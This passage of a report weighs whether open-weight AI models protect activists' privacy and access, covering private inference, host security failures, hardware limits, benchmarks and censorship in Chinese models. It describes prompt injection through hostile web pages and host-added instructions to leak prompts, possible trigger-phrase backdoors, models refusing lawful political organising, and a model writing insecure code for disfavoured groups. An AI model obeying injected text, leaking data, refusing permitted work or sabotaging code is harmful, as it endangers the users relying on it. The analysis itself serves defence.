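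Dragos advises customers to deal directly with the company that runs the model and to avoid reseller marketplaces. Using an open-weight model doesn't by itself keep a prompt private. If the dissident sends the names of the march leaders through a chain of hosts she has never heard of, she may well be taking a bigger risk than if she had used ChatGPT. But an open-weight model gives her a choice of hosts, including some designed so that they can't read her prompt.

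### How private inference works

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the parts of private inference fit together. For the dissident's march plan, the process would go like this:

1. The host starts the model on a machine whose processor and graphics chip isolate the work from everything else the host runs. The host's staff can switch the machine off, but they aren't supposed to be able to look inside it.
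2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code on the machine and signs a certificate, known as an attestation, stating which code is running.
3. The dissident's app asks for this certificate before it sends anything. It checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with the one published for the host's source code, which anyone can read.
4. If they match, the app encrypts her prompt so that only the protected machine can decrypt it.
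5. Any company in between passes on the encrypted prompt without being able to read it. Inside the machine, one program decrypts it and another runs the model.
6. The machine encrypts the answer and sends it back.

The host can also record its certificates in a public log, so an auditor can later check which code was running on the day the dissident sent her plan.

A court order would get less from such a host than from OpenAI. The host might know the dissident's email address, how she paid, when she connected and roughly how much text she sent, but it would have no readable prompt to hand over. A court could order the host to install code that secretly copied prompts, but that would change the fingerprint, and an app that checked it properly would refuse to send anything. To get around this, the government would need to forge a certificate, which requires the signing keys that chip makers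 try very hard to protect.

Maple AI, the service behind two of the hackathon projects, works this way. Lee says it is about as easy to use as ChatGPT. Its models include GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are too big for most laptops. Maple has a free plan and a $20-a-month Pro plan, which adds a desktop program that can work on the user's files. It also accepts bitcoin, so someone who gets bitcoin anonymously and does nothing else to reveal their identity can use Maple without giving a name. Anonymity matters here because governments ask the AI companies for names and payment details far more often than for chats.

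Lee, who gets no money from Maple, writes that it "can't spy on your conversations". That describes the design accurately, but Lee was writing a user guide and didn't audit the service. How much the design protects a dissident in practice depends on the software around the hardware, and other companies had serious problems with their software in November.

### How it has failed

Phala is a host that runs only on protected hardware, and Miller reports that it was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter removed. Used properly, the hardware should have stopped the attack that Moore's test uncovered. But the server that attackers broke into was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attackers also had to get in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected machine. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems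 at Phala.

NEAR AI's hardware worked as intended, but the software inside the protected machine had a flaw. NEAR AI serves its models with an open-source program called SGLang. One of SGLang's controls can run incoming data as code, so it is meant to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached the controls through a second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, and ran malicious code. The certificate didn't help because it proves which code a host has installed, not that the code is safe.

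Venice, a reseller, had a weakness in its encryption. The dissident's app has to specify the key that the protected machine uses to encrypt the answer. Venice's system sent that key outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrote it with every request, so an employee or an intruder could have substituted another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow, who reported the problem, pointed out that Venice or Phala could also add an instruction to repeat everything said so far. The model would then have repeated the dissident's prompts, including the march leaders' names, in an answer that somebody else could read.

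The code is public, so anyone can look for such flaws, but few people do. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review by the firm zkSecurity of a component called dstack, and of no provider that pays outsiders to find bugs. Volunteers do most of the checking. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, noticed in August that the SGLang controls had no password, but missed the other steps in the attack. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed the flaw in Venice's encryption.

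Protected hardware is still useful despite this poor record for one month. At an ordinary host, any employee with the right access or intruder who reaches the right server can read prompts. Getting prompts from NEAR AI took two separate bugs, and Phala had left its main protection switched off. For a group that can't run a good enough model itself, a host like Maple is probably the best place to send sensitive prompts. It would still be sensible to replace the march leaders' names with initials, since the plan will be just as good without them.

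### What OpenAI and Anthropic are building

OpenAI presented a version of private inference at DevDay on 29 September, as part of a privacy package for businesses. On 25 November Sam Altman said the company had begun testing it with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, writes that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and that outsiders can verify its security. OpenAI hasn't announced a price, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Another part of the package is meant to let automated systems check for misuse without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

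Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference, which Miller cites as earlier work of the same kind. In September it also announced a scheme that stores business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with keys they hold. Automatic monitoring sends warnings to the customer without an Anthropic employee reading the chats. The two companies' plans protect different things, although ifeng treats them as much the same idea. Customer-held keys leave Anthropic with much less to give a court later, but its servers can still read a prompt while they answer it, which private inference is meant to prevent.

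None of this helps Gladstein's dissident yet, because she isn't a business customer and can't join a small test. If she wants to use a capable general-purpose model on someone else's server without the server's owner reading her prompts, her choices in December 2026 are mostly open-weight models on services like Maple. In practice, Gladstein's "only" is close to the truth for now, as long as "open weights" means a local model or one on a well-run host with protected hardware.

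But a certificate can cover a secret model as well as a published one, provided outsiders can inspect the code that handles the prompt. If OpenAI and Anthropic offered private inference to everyone with an ordinary account, Gladstein would have to drop the word "only" or limit it to people who don't want their prompts on anyone else's computer. Even the limited claim would have minor exceptions, since some phone makers build small models into their devices without publishing the weights.

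Open weights would still be useful for privacy in that future. A Phala customer who stopped trusting the company in November could take the same model to another host, while a customer who stopped trusting OpenAI's hardware would have to give up the model too. OpenAI could also withdraw private inference or limit it to businesses, and nobody else could offer it for GPT.

### What a local model leaves exposed

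If the dissident runs the model on her laptop with the network off, no company has her prompt, so none can lose it or hand it over. She can do this with free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp. Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends prompts to a server, so she would have to make sure she wasn't using it. Dragos thinks running your own model makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work, partly because the hardware is expensive, but the names of a protest's leaders are surely sensitive enough to justify it.

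The police may take the laptop. Many local chat programs save conversations, so they could find the whole plan there, along with everything else she has asked. Encrypting the disk helps if the laptop is switched off when they take it and they can't force her to give them the password. A ChatGPT user has much the same problem, because anyone who picks up her unlocked laptop can read her old chats. But a friend could log in from somewhere else and delete them.

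Spyware is worse, because the activist may never find out about it. If it records her keystrokes or her screen, it captures her prompts before they are encrypted. It would work equally well whether she used a local model, Maple or ChatGPT. A government that can infect her laptop doesn't need a warrant to get her prompts from OpenAI, and would probably prefer the laptop because it also holds her email and contacts.

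Agents create a different problem because they send information to outside services. Suppose she asks a local agent for a march route that avoids police stations. The model runs on her laptop, but it has no information about tomorrow's roadworks, so the agent looks them up. It sends a search engine the names of the streets, opens the city's traffic page and downloads a map. Nobody outside has seen her prompt, but the search company could probably work out most of the route, and would have her internet address as well. Protected hardware doesn't solve this. In Lee's example, Maple's chatbot ran a series of web searches before it answered, and the search engine had to read the search terms to run them.

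Lee warns that a program such as Maple's desktop agent, Claude or Codex could delete files or share data, and suggests running it in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the computer, with only the files it needs. The Human Rights Foundation similarly advises keeping agents away from sensitive files. A hostile web page can include hidden text that tells the agent to send files it can access somewhere else, and the model may follow those instructions wherever it runs.

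A group that shares one model among its staff has to be careful about the network too. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, and that only 2% had a basic login check. The count isn't specific to activists, but a small organisation could easily make the same mistake when setting up a model on an office computer for staff to use from home. Strangers might then be able to use the model, and perhaps read what others had asked it.

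The download also leaves a trace. Encryption hides the name of the file, but her internet provider can normally see that she connected to Hugging Face and received, say, 15 gigabytes. Someone might guess the model from the size. The download reveals nothing about the march, and millions of people use the site for ordinary reasons, but it could still attract attention in a country where few people do or where the police are already watching her. She could use a VPN if she has one she trusts, or copy the model from a friend and check the hash.

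## Whether activists can get and run capable models

Running a model on her own laptop gives Gladstein's dissident the most privacy, but it only helps if the laptop can run a model good enough for the work. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't run the agents activists need. He still argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that open-weight models are easier to get, because closed models generally require a credit card, while "no one can stop you from downloading a local model".

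### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory while the model runs. The space they take up is roughly:

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers have traditionally stored each weight in 16 bits. People who run models at home usually compress each weight to 4 bits by rounding it to one of 16 levels. This makes the answers slightly worse but cuts the memory needed to a quarter. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, and one with 1 trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes.

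The model also needs memory for the text it is handling, because it stores some intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of about the smaller size, these take up roughly 131 kilobytes per token. A prompt of 8,000 tokens, or perhaps 6,000 English words, adds about 1 gigabyte, and 100,000 tokens would add about 13 gigabytes. Newer models often need less. But Persian and Thai text usually breaks into more tokens than English, so a dissident in Iran or Thailand would run out of memory with a shorter text.

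This is a large part of why a phone can run a chatbot but struggles to run an agent. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs small ones on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Both phones have 12 gigabytes of memory, some of which the phone's own software needs. To qualify for the tests in Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, a model has to fit into 8 gigabytes, including working memory for about 8,000 tokens. The 8-billion-weight model qualifies because it needs 4 gigabytes for its weights and 1 for working memory. But an agent's prompt grows with every action. If the agent reads a few long reports and its prompt reaches 100,000 tokens, the same model needs 17 gigabytes.

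*How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* says that by May 2026 people could run a fully local chatbot on an iPhone.

| | 8 billion weights at 4 bits | 1 trillion weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 4 GB | 500 GB |
| Phone | A high-end phone with 12 GB, about $1,100 | None |
| Laptop | An ordinary one with 16 GB, about $1,000 or less | None |
| Larger machine | Not needed | Two linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each, about $19,000, or a server with eight 80 GB AI chips, roughly $250,000 or more |

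The prices are approximate and date from 2025. Memory chips have since become scarcer, so the same machines could well cost more in late 2026. A single 512-gigabyte Mac Studio could hold the trillion weights, but that would leave only 12 gigabytes for the text and everything else.

Open models of this size and larger already exist. The French company Mistral's open-weight Large 4 has a trillion weights. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it scored below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is as large as Kimi K3. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives a one-line command for starting it, but the model is too large to run on a laptop. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026) gives the size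 of the files as 5.6 terabytes before compression to 4 bits per weight.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token. Many recent models work this way, which makes them much faster. It doesn't save memory, though, because the next token may use different weights, so the machine has to keep all of them loaded.

Models with roughly 15 to 40 billion weights fall between those that run on phones and those that need servers, and a good laptop or gaming computer can run them. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November by the American company Thinking Machines, has 26 billion. By the formula, its weights need 13 gigabytes of memory, so a laptop with 24 gigabytes or more should be able to run it. Models like this are the most realistic candidates for what Gladstein wants.

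### How far behind the models are

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into an Intelligence Index. It introduced a harder version on 27 October. The table gives scores on that version from October to early December.

| Model | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Not public | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | 46 |
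| Claude Haiku 5.5 (closed) | Not public | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Too large for most laptops | 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | Not public | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 13 GB | 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B | 18 GB | 14 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 7.5 GB | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15 GB | 6 |

In October, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 12 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Moonshot had not yet published the open model's weights. Moonshot released them on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger closed models, so the lead has probably grown.

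The lead over models that fit on a laptop was 38 points. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that two slightly larger models, Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, also scored 20. The lower scores come from Artificial Analysis' December 2026 article on MiniCPM5-15B. Muse Glimmer's score of 6 is disappointing because Meta released it partly for the kind of private assistants Gladstein describes.

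How far open models trail depends heavily on the test. On the previous version of the index, the best open model trailed by only 3 points. The new version is probably the better guide because it relies more on private questions, which developers can't train their models to answer. But a quarter of its score comes from science, including research-level physics, which matters little for organizing a protest. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of all the models Artificial Analysis measured.

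*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the hardware they need. It found in September that, on the older, more forgiving index, the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

The gaps in months are smaller than the scores might suggest:

- **Best open-weight models, overall.** Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 they had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. It published this in May.
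- **Best open-weight models, cybersecurity.** The gap was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
- **Models for a home computer.** In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming chip costing under $2,500, could run models matching the best closed ones from six to twelve months earlier.

The figure for home computers is more than a year old and may be out of date. Epoch also warned at the time that developers of small open models were more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real gap might be longer.

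A lag of a few months can still make a noticeable difference. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). So if the best closed model can do a job that takes a person twelve hours, the best open one can do a job that takes about seven. This is an average across many tasks, mostly technical ones, and the open model in this comparison needs a server.

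### What the small models can do for an activist

Activists mostly want help with translation, drafting, coding and long tasks that AI agents carry out. None of the benchmarks above measures exactly these uses, so some of what follows is judgement.

Translation and drafting suit a small model best because the activist supplies the facts. She can paste in a witness statement and ask for an English translation, or give the model five points to turn into a press release. If she knows both languages, she can check the translation in minutes. Quality will vary a lot by language, since small models are trained on far less Pashto than Spanish, and a mistranslated statement could do harm in an asylum case.

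She shouldn't rely on the model for facts, though. Artificial Analysis scored models on a test that rewards correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones. MiniCPM5-15B got −2 and Qwen3.8 27B got −6, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 48. A negative score means that wrong answers outweighed right ones. If she asks which law the police will use against an unregistered march, a small model might well cite one that doesn't exist.

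The right model for coding depends on the job. A one-page website with a schedule and a map is easy to build, and the activist can see whether it works. Software that protects people is much harder, and even the best models often fail at professional work. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46% of the time on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model on that test, passed 28% of the time. A messaging app can look finished and still leak its users' locations, so an activist without a programmer to check the code probably shouldn't build one with a model that runs on a laptop.

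Small models are weakest at long agent tasks, which require them to choose dozens of actions in a row. Mistakes accumulate, so a difference in accuracy that would hardly matter in a chat can make an agent fail most of the time. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors, it will complete a 30-step task about 21% of the time (0.95^30). At 99% accuracy per step, it will succeed about 74% of the time.

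Small models are also slow on a laptop. Inkling 2 Mini produces about 152,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, most of them reasoning. Thinking Machines' servers generate them in nine minutes, but a laptop producing 30 tokens a second would take nearly an hour and a half. Gladstein's dissident has until dawn, so she could perhaps run a handful of such tasks.

People disagree about how capable larger open-weight models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. But when Epoch's researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and building interactive data tools, no model reliably met their standards. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled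 even with the well-defined tasks. The 11 tasks are fairly close to what HRF's activists want models to do.

Epoch's test was strict because it gave each model one attempt and no human help, whereas an activist can tell her agent to try again. Open models also appear to do better in real use. Kimi K3.1 Pro came 13th overall and first among open-weight models in Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on how people's own agent sessions turn out. Its score came from more than 17,500 sessions, according to 问舟. Gladstein's claim that open models are good enough for activists is reasonable for Kimi K3.1 Pro with a person supervising it. For models that fit on a laptop, the claim holds for text and simple programs but not yet for agents.

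The exceptions are small models built for one narrow job. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A group that needed only to blur faces in protest photos or transcribe interviews in one language could probably use a similarly small model.

### Where the companies don't offer their models

Gladstein's dissident might be in Iran, India or Thailand. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered their chatbots in India and Thailand, but none offered them in Iran, mainland China, Russia or North Korea. OpenAI and Anthropic also left Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela off their lists of supported countries. The companies revise their lists, so current availability may differ.

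These exclusions apply to several of the world's most repressive countries, which supports Gladstein's case better than his point about credit cards does. Some are due to US sanctions. Others are the companies' own choice, or were made because the companies expected the government to block the service anyway, as China does with ChatGPT.

People get around the exclusions with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. This breaks the companies' rules, and they close accounts when they notice. A company may also ask for a phone number at sign-up. In countries where people have to show identification to buy a SIM card, the number ties the account to a name the government already has. A person who downloads a local model avoids both problems.

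Hosted open-weight models only partly avoid the access restrictions on closed models. An American host has to obey the same sanctions as OpenAI, so it could turn away an Iranian dissident. But anyone can host an open-weight model, including companies in countries without those sanctions. The dissident would then have to decide whether to trust a host in, say, Malaysia or rely on a VPN and a false address.

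### Whether activists need a bank card

Gladstein's claim about credit cards is wrong for basic use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have free versions, which are enough for someone who only wants a speech translated. In India, OpenAI began selling a cheap plan called ChatGPT Go in August 2025 and accepted payment through UPI, the country's system for transfers between bank accounts. It later offered the plan free for a year. People can often pay for subscriptions through Apple's or Google's app stores, sometimes with gift cards bought for cash.

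His claim is more accurate for heavy use. Free versions limit how much people can ask, and an agent uses far more computation than a chat. People who need more than the free limit can have difficulty paying directly. For example, Visa and Mastercard stopped working with Russian banks in 2022, so a Russian activist who has the money may not have a card that an American company can charge. Proxy services that accept bitcoin solve this for some people, as HRF's own toolkit shows.

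Price may exclude more activists than cards do, but it varies widely by model. Artificial Analysis spent $10.04 per task on its index with Claude Opus 5.5 at the highest setting, $1.27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and $0.15 with GPT-6 Luna. An activist whose agent did ten such tasks a day would pay about $3,000 a month for Opus 5.5, $380 for Sol, or $45 for Luna.

Luna complicates Gladstein's argument because it is a closed model that is both cheaper and better than the laptop models. Artificial Analysis puts Inkling 2 Mini at $0.59 per task on Thinking Machines' servers, almost four times Luna's cost, with a score 8 points lower. Running Inkling at home would cost only electricity, but an activist would first have to buy the laptop.

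Local models therefore replace one payment barrier with another. A $2,500 gaming chip, not including the rest of the computer, costs as much as 125 months of the $20-a-month Maple plan that Lee recommends.

### Whether anyone can stop a download

Governments can block access to Hugging Face, and China has done so since 2023. Chinese developers still get open-weight models in large numbers, because volunteers run copies of the site and Alibaba runs a similar one called ModelScope. The block would be a nuisance at most for a programmer in Shanghai, but it is a harder problem for a dissident there, since ModelScope operates under Chinese law and could remove a model or tell the police who downloaded it.

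Sanctions are another possible obstacle. Hugging Face is an American company, so it has to follow US sanctions on Iran. In 2022, after protests broke out there, the US Treasury widened a licence that allows American companies to offer Iranians communication software and some cloud services. It isn't clear whether the licence covers AI models, and companies often refuse service when they are unsure.

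An internet shutdown stops downloads altogether. Iran cut off nearly all access for about a week in November 2019, and again during the war with Israel in June 2025. The Taliban did the same across Afghanistan for two days in the autumn of 2025. Governments tend to shut down the internet during protests, when Gladstein's dissident would most want her model.

The strongest case for a local model is an internet shutdown, provided she downloaded the model beforehand. ChatGPT, Claude, Maple and every other hosted service would be out of reach, but the copy on her laptop could still translate and draft text, such as a leaflet for her to print. It couldn't look up road closures or send the plan to volunteers, so it would be much less useful as an agent.

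Slow connections also limit which models people can download. At 10 megabits a second, the 4-gigabyte model takes just under an hour, Inkling 2 Mini about three hours, and a trillion-weight model between four and five days. Someone on an expensive mobile plan might not be able to afford the data for Inkling 2 Mini, let alone the trillion-weight model.

Gladstein's claim is wrong about Hugging Face, which a government can block, but nearly right about the model file. A government can't easily stop people from passing a 13-gigabyte file around on memory sticks, but it can make sure that most people never come across a copy and that the few who do need a friend with some technical skill.

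### Who can use what in December 2026

An activist with an ordinary laptop can already use a local model if her work is mostly text. A lawyer can use a small model to summarise confidential testimony, or a journalist to translate messages from a source, without showing anyone the material, though both have to check the output. An activist with only a phone can do a little of this with short documents.

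A group with a technical member and several thousand dollars can do more. It could run one of the 30-billion-weight models on an office computer for simple coding and short, supervised agent tasks. Organisations in exile are most likely to be in this position, because they can buy hardware legally and are unlikely to be raided by police. Activists inside Iran or Belarus have the most to gain from keeping everything local, but they will often find it hard to buy a powerful computer and even harder to explain why they have one.

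Most of the agent work that Gladstein describes needs a host such as Maple. Hosts can charge little largely because their customers share the hardware. A server can work for someone else while an activist sleeps, whereas her own graphics chip would sit idle. In *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI*, Tangermann (2026) reports Altman's argument that it makes no sense for people to run models at home. Altman has a point about cost for most customers, though his company rents out models. People who fear a raid or a shutdown still have reasons to accept a slower, less capable model on their own hardware.

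Cost is a problem for professional developers too. Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the difficulties of using open models, and 27% named the cost of computing, while 17% said the models weren't good enough. Most respondents wrote software at work, and activists have less money.

### What capable local AI would require

Gladstein's scene could become ordinary only if a model about as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro could fit on a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 108 times as many weights as Inkling 2 Mini, so developers would have to get the same ability from about a hundredth as many weights.

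Progress has been fast, although most measurements of it are of price. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which looks only at open models and removes the effect of cheaper chips, estimates that better methods cut the cost about threefold a year.

If the memory required shrank threefold a year, a hundredfold reduction would take a little over four years. If it shrank thirteenfold a year, the same reduction would take less than two. The slower rate is probably the better guide, because cheaper chips and price competition don't reduce the memory a model needs. Both estimates are guesses, since a model can become cheaper to run without needing less memory. Epoch found in 2025 that models on home computers caught up with the frontier within a year, which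 suggests a faster pace, but the latest scores for small models make it seem unlikely that this still holds.

Laptops could also come with more memory. One with 128 gigabytes can hold a model with about 200 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, and leave some room for text. Such laptops exist but cost several thousand dollars, and memory prices would have to fall a long way before activists commonly owned them. Agents could also use less memory by storing less text, for instance by summarising a long report once instead of keeping the full text at every step.

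By the time a laptop can run a model as capable as today's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best hosted models will be better still. The gap matters if an activist is competing with a government that uses those hosted models. It matters much less for translating testimony or building a website, because an activist could reasonably stop upgrading once her model did these tasks well enough.

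## Relying on models made in China

A dissident who wants the strongest open-weight model will probably use a Chinese one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, whose developer has to obey a government that jails dissidents. She has more choice among models that run on a laptop, because the American Inkling 2 Mini scores as well as Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.8 27B. Dependence on China is mostly a problem for people who need a bigger model, whether they run it on their own server or use a host such as Maple.

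### What comes with the download

Running Kimi on her own machine keeps the dissident's prompts from Moonshot, but an agent can still send files and messages. In principle, a developer could train a model to leak data whenever it sees a certain phrase. US officials worry about hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but Albergotti writes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026) that no solid evidence has ever supported this fear. That is only mildly reassuring, since testers might never use the phrase that triggers the leak. The dissident can protect herself by limiting which sites her agent can reach, wherever the model comes from.

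Chinese law has a more obvious effect on what models say. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, summarise rules that took effect in August 2023, under which generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite separatism or harm the nation's image. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment before launch. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, audits how models answer sensitive political questions.

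A company can meet these rules by filtering its service, by training the model to comply, or both. A filter runs on the company's servers and checks prompts and answers. The dissident avoids the filter by downloading the weights, but the weights still carry the effects of training. Tests of the weights are therefore more useful to her than tests of a company's app.

### Refusing to help

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. The difference in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive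 topics, which suggests that the cause was censorship and not just weaker models. Pan and Xu call the models "off-the-shelf", so it is unclear how much of these results came from DeepSeek's weights and how much from its service.

Activists mostly want help with tasks. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models would give it. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent politics, such as organising a petition or individually writing about a policy. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused the requests in English.

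| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one Chinese and one American | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, helped plan a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Organising evidently prompts refusals at least as much as dissent does, and it is what Gladstein's dissident wants help with.

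An activist in China would therefore have far more trouble with these models than one in Canada. The outcome in Iran is less certain, because every foreign request in the study was set in a democracy. The models might treat a march in Tehran like one in Toronto, or more like one in Beijing.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, outright refusals depended much less on the country. But 23% of the political answers avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. An activist could easily mistake a vague, heavily qualified answer for the best the model can do.

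The researchers counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals and couldn't separate the effects of the filters from those of the models' weights. Their figures for the four Chinese models may therefore overstate how often a downloaded copy would refuse.

### Slanted answers

A model can mislead even when it answers a question. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda. The models came from ten companies, some Chinese and others that had built on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of official Chinese messaging. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for the work. The team generally asked each question only three times, so the results are more useful as examples than as measurements.

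The team compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model. The downloadable version, which they used on Hugging Face without web access, closely followed the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version in Moonshot's own chatbot could search the web and gave balanced answers on some of these subjects, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to answer, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

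The dissident would avoid that filter by downloading the weights, but she would also lose the web sources that had balanced some of the answers. When the team asked the model in English about organising cross-border protests, without naming a country, it answered as if they meant China and advised complying with national laws. An Iranian dissident could get equally useless advice unless she says where she is.

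The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measures how often models' answers match Chinese Communist Party talking points. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as American models did. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two reports' scores aren't directly comparable because CAISI added questions after the DeepSeek report.

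CAISI didn't specify in its write-up on Kimi whether it tested the weights or Moonshot's service. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, and it probably did the same with Kimi.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The 7% figure for Kimi in English is easier to believe because it does little to support that message.

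CAISI seems to have stopped publishing results on censorship. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained about this to Lutnick in August. CAISI's 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cover hacking, coding and science but not censorship. The official censorship figures are therefore for models that newer releases have overtaken.

Questions in Chinese usually produce the most slanted answers, but not always. Colville and colleagues found that answers in English from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models aggressively defended China's conduct in Xinjiang, while its answers in Thai and Hindi cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

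A model's answer can even depend on which Chinese script is used. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) ran downloaded models on a single gaming chip and asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. One model gave a 91% probability of yes in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, but only 6% in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and 3% in English. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature and so has a stake in the answer, but also tested similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea and found almost no difference between the scripts.

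That model was Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company Nvidia. Ko checked 740,000 Chinese-language web documents and found that text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional characters. A model trained on the web could pick up this slant without anyone at Nvidia intending it. Nvidia also trained Bolt partly on text that Chinese models had generated, but Ko couldn't establish whether that text contributed to the slant.

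Western models also avoid some political subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models about political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations. It found refusals and omissions in models from China, Russia and the West, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. It found that Chinese models made for foreign users gave different descriptions from those made for domestic users.

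A Chinese model's slant may hardly affect the dissident if her work has nothing to do with China, but a Uyghur, Tibetan or Hong Kong activist should not trust such a model to summarise their own cause.

### Insecure code for groups Beijing targets

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when told that the code was for a group Beijing dislikes. According to its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike ran the full downloadable model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could have affected the results.

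The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They ran every combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts. They then used another AI model to assess how secure the code was.

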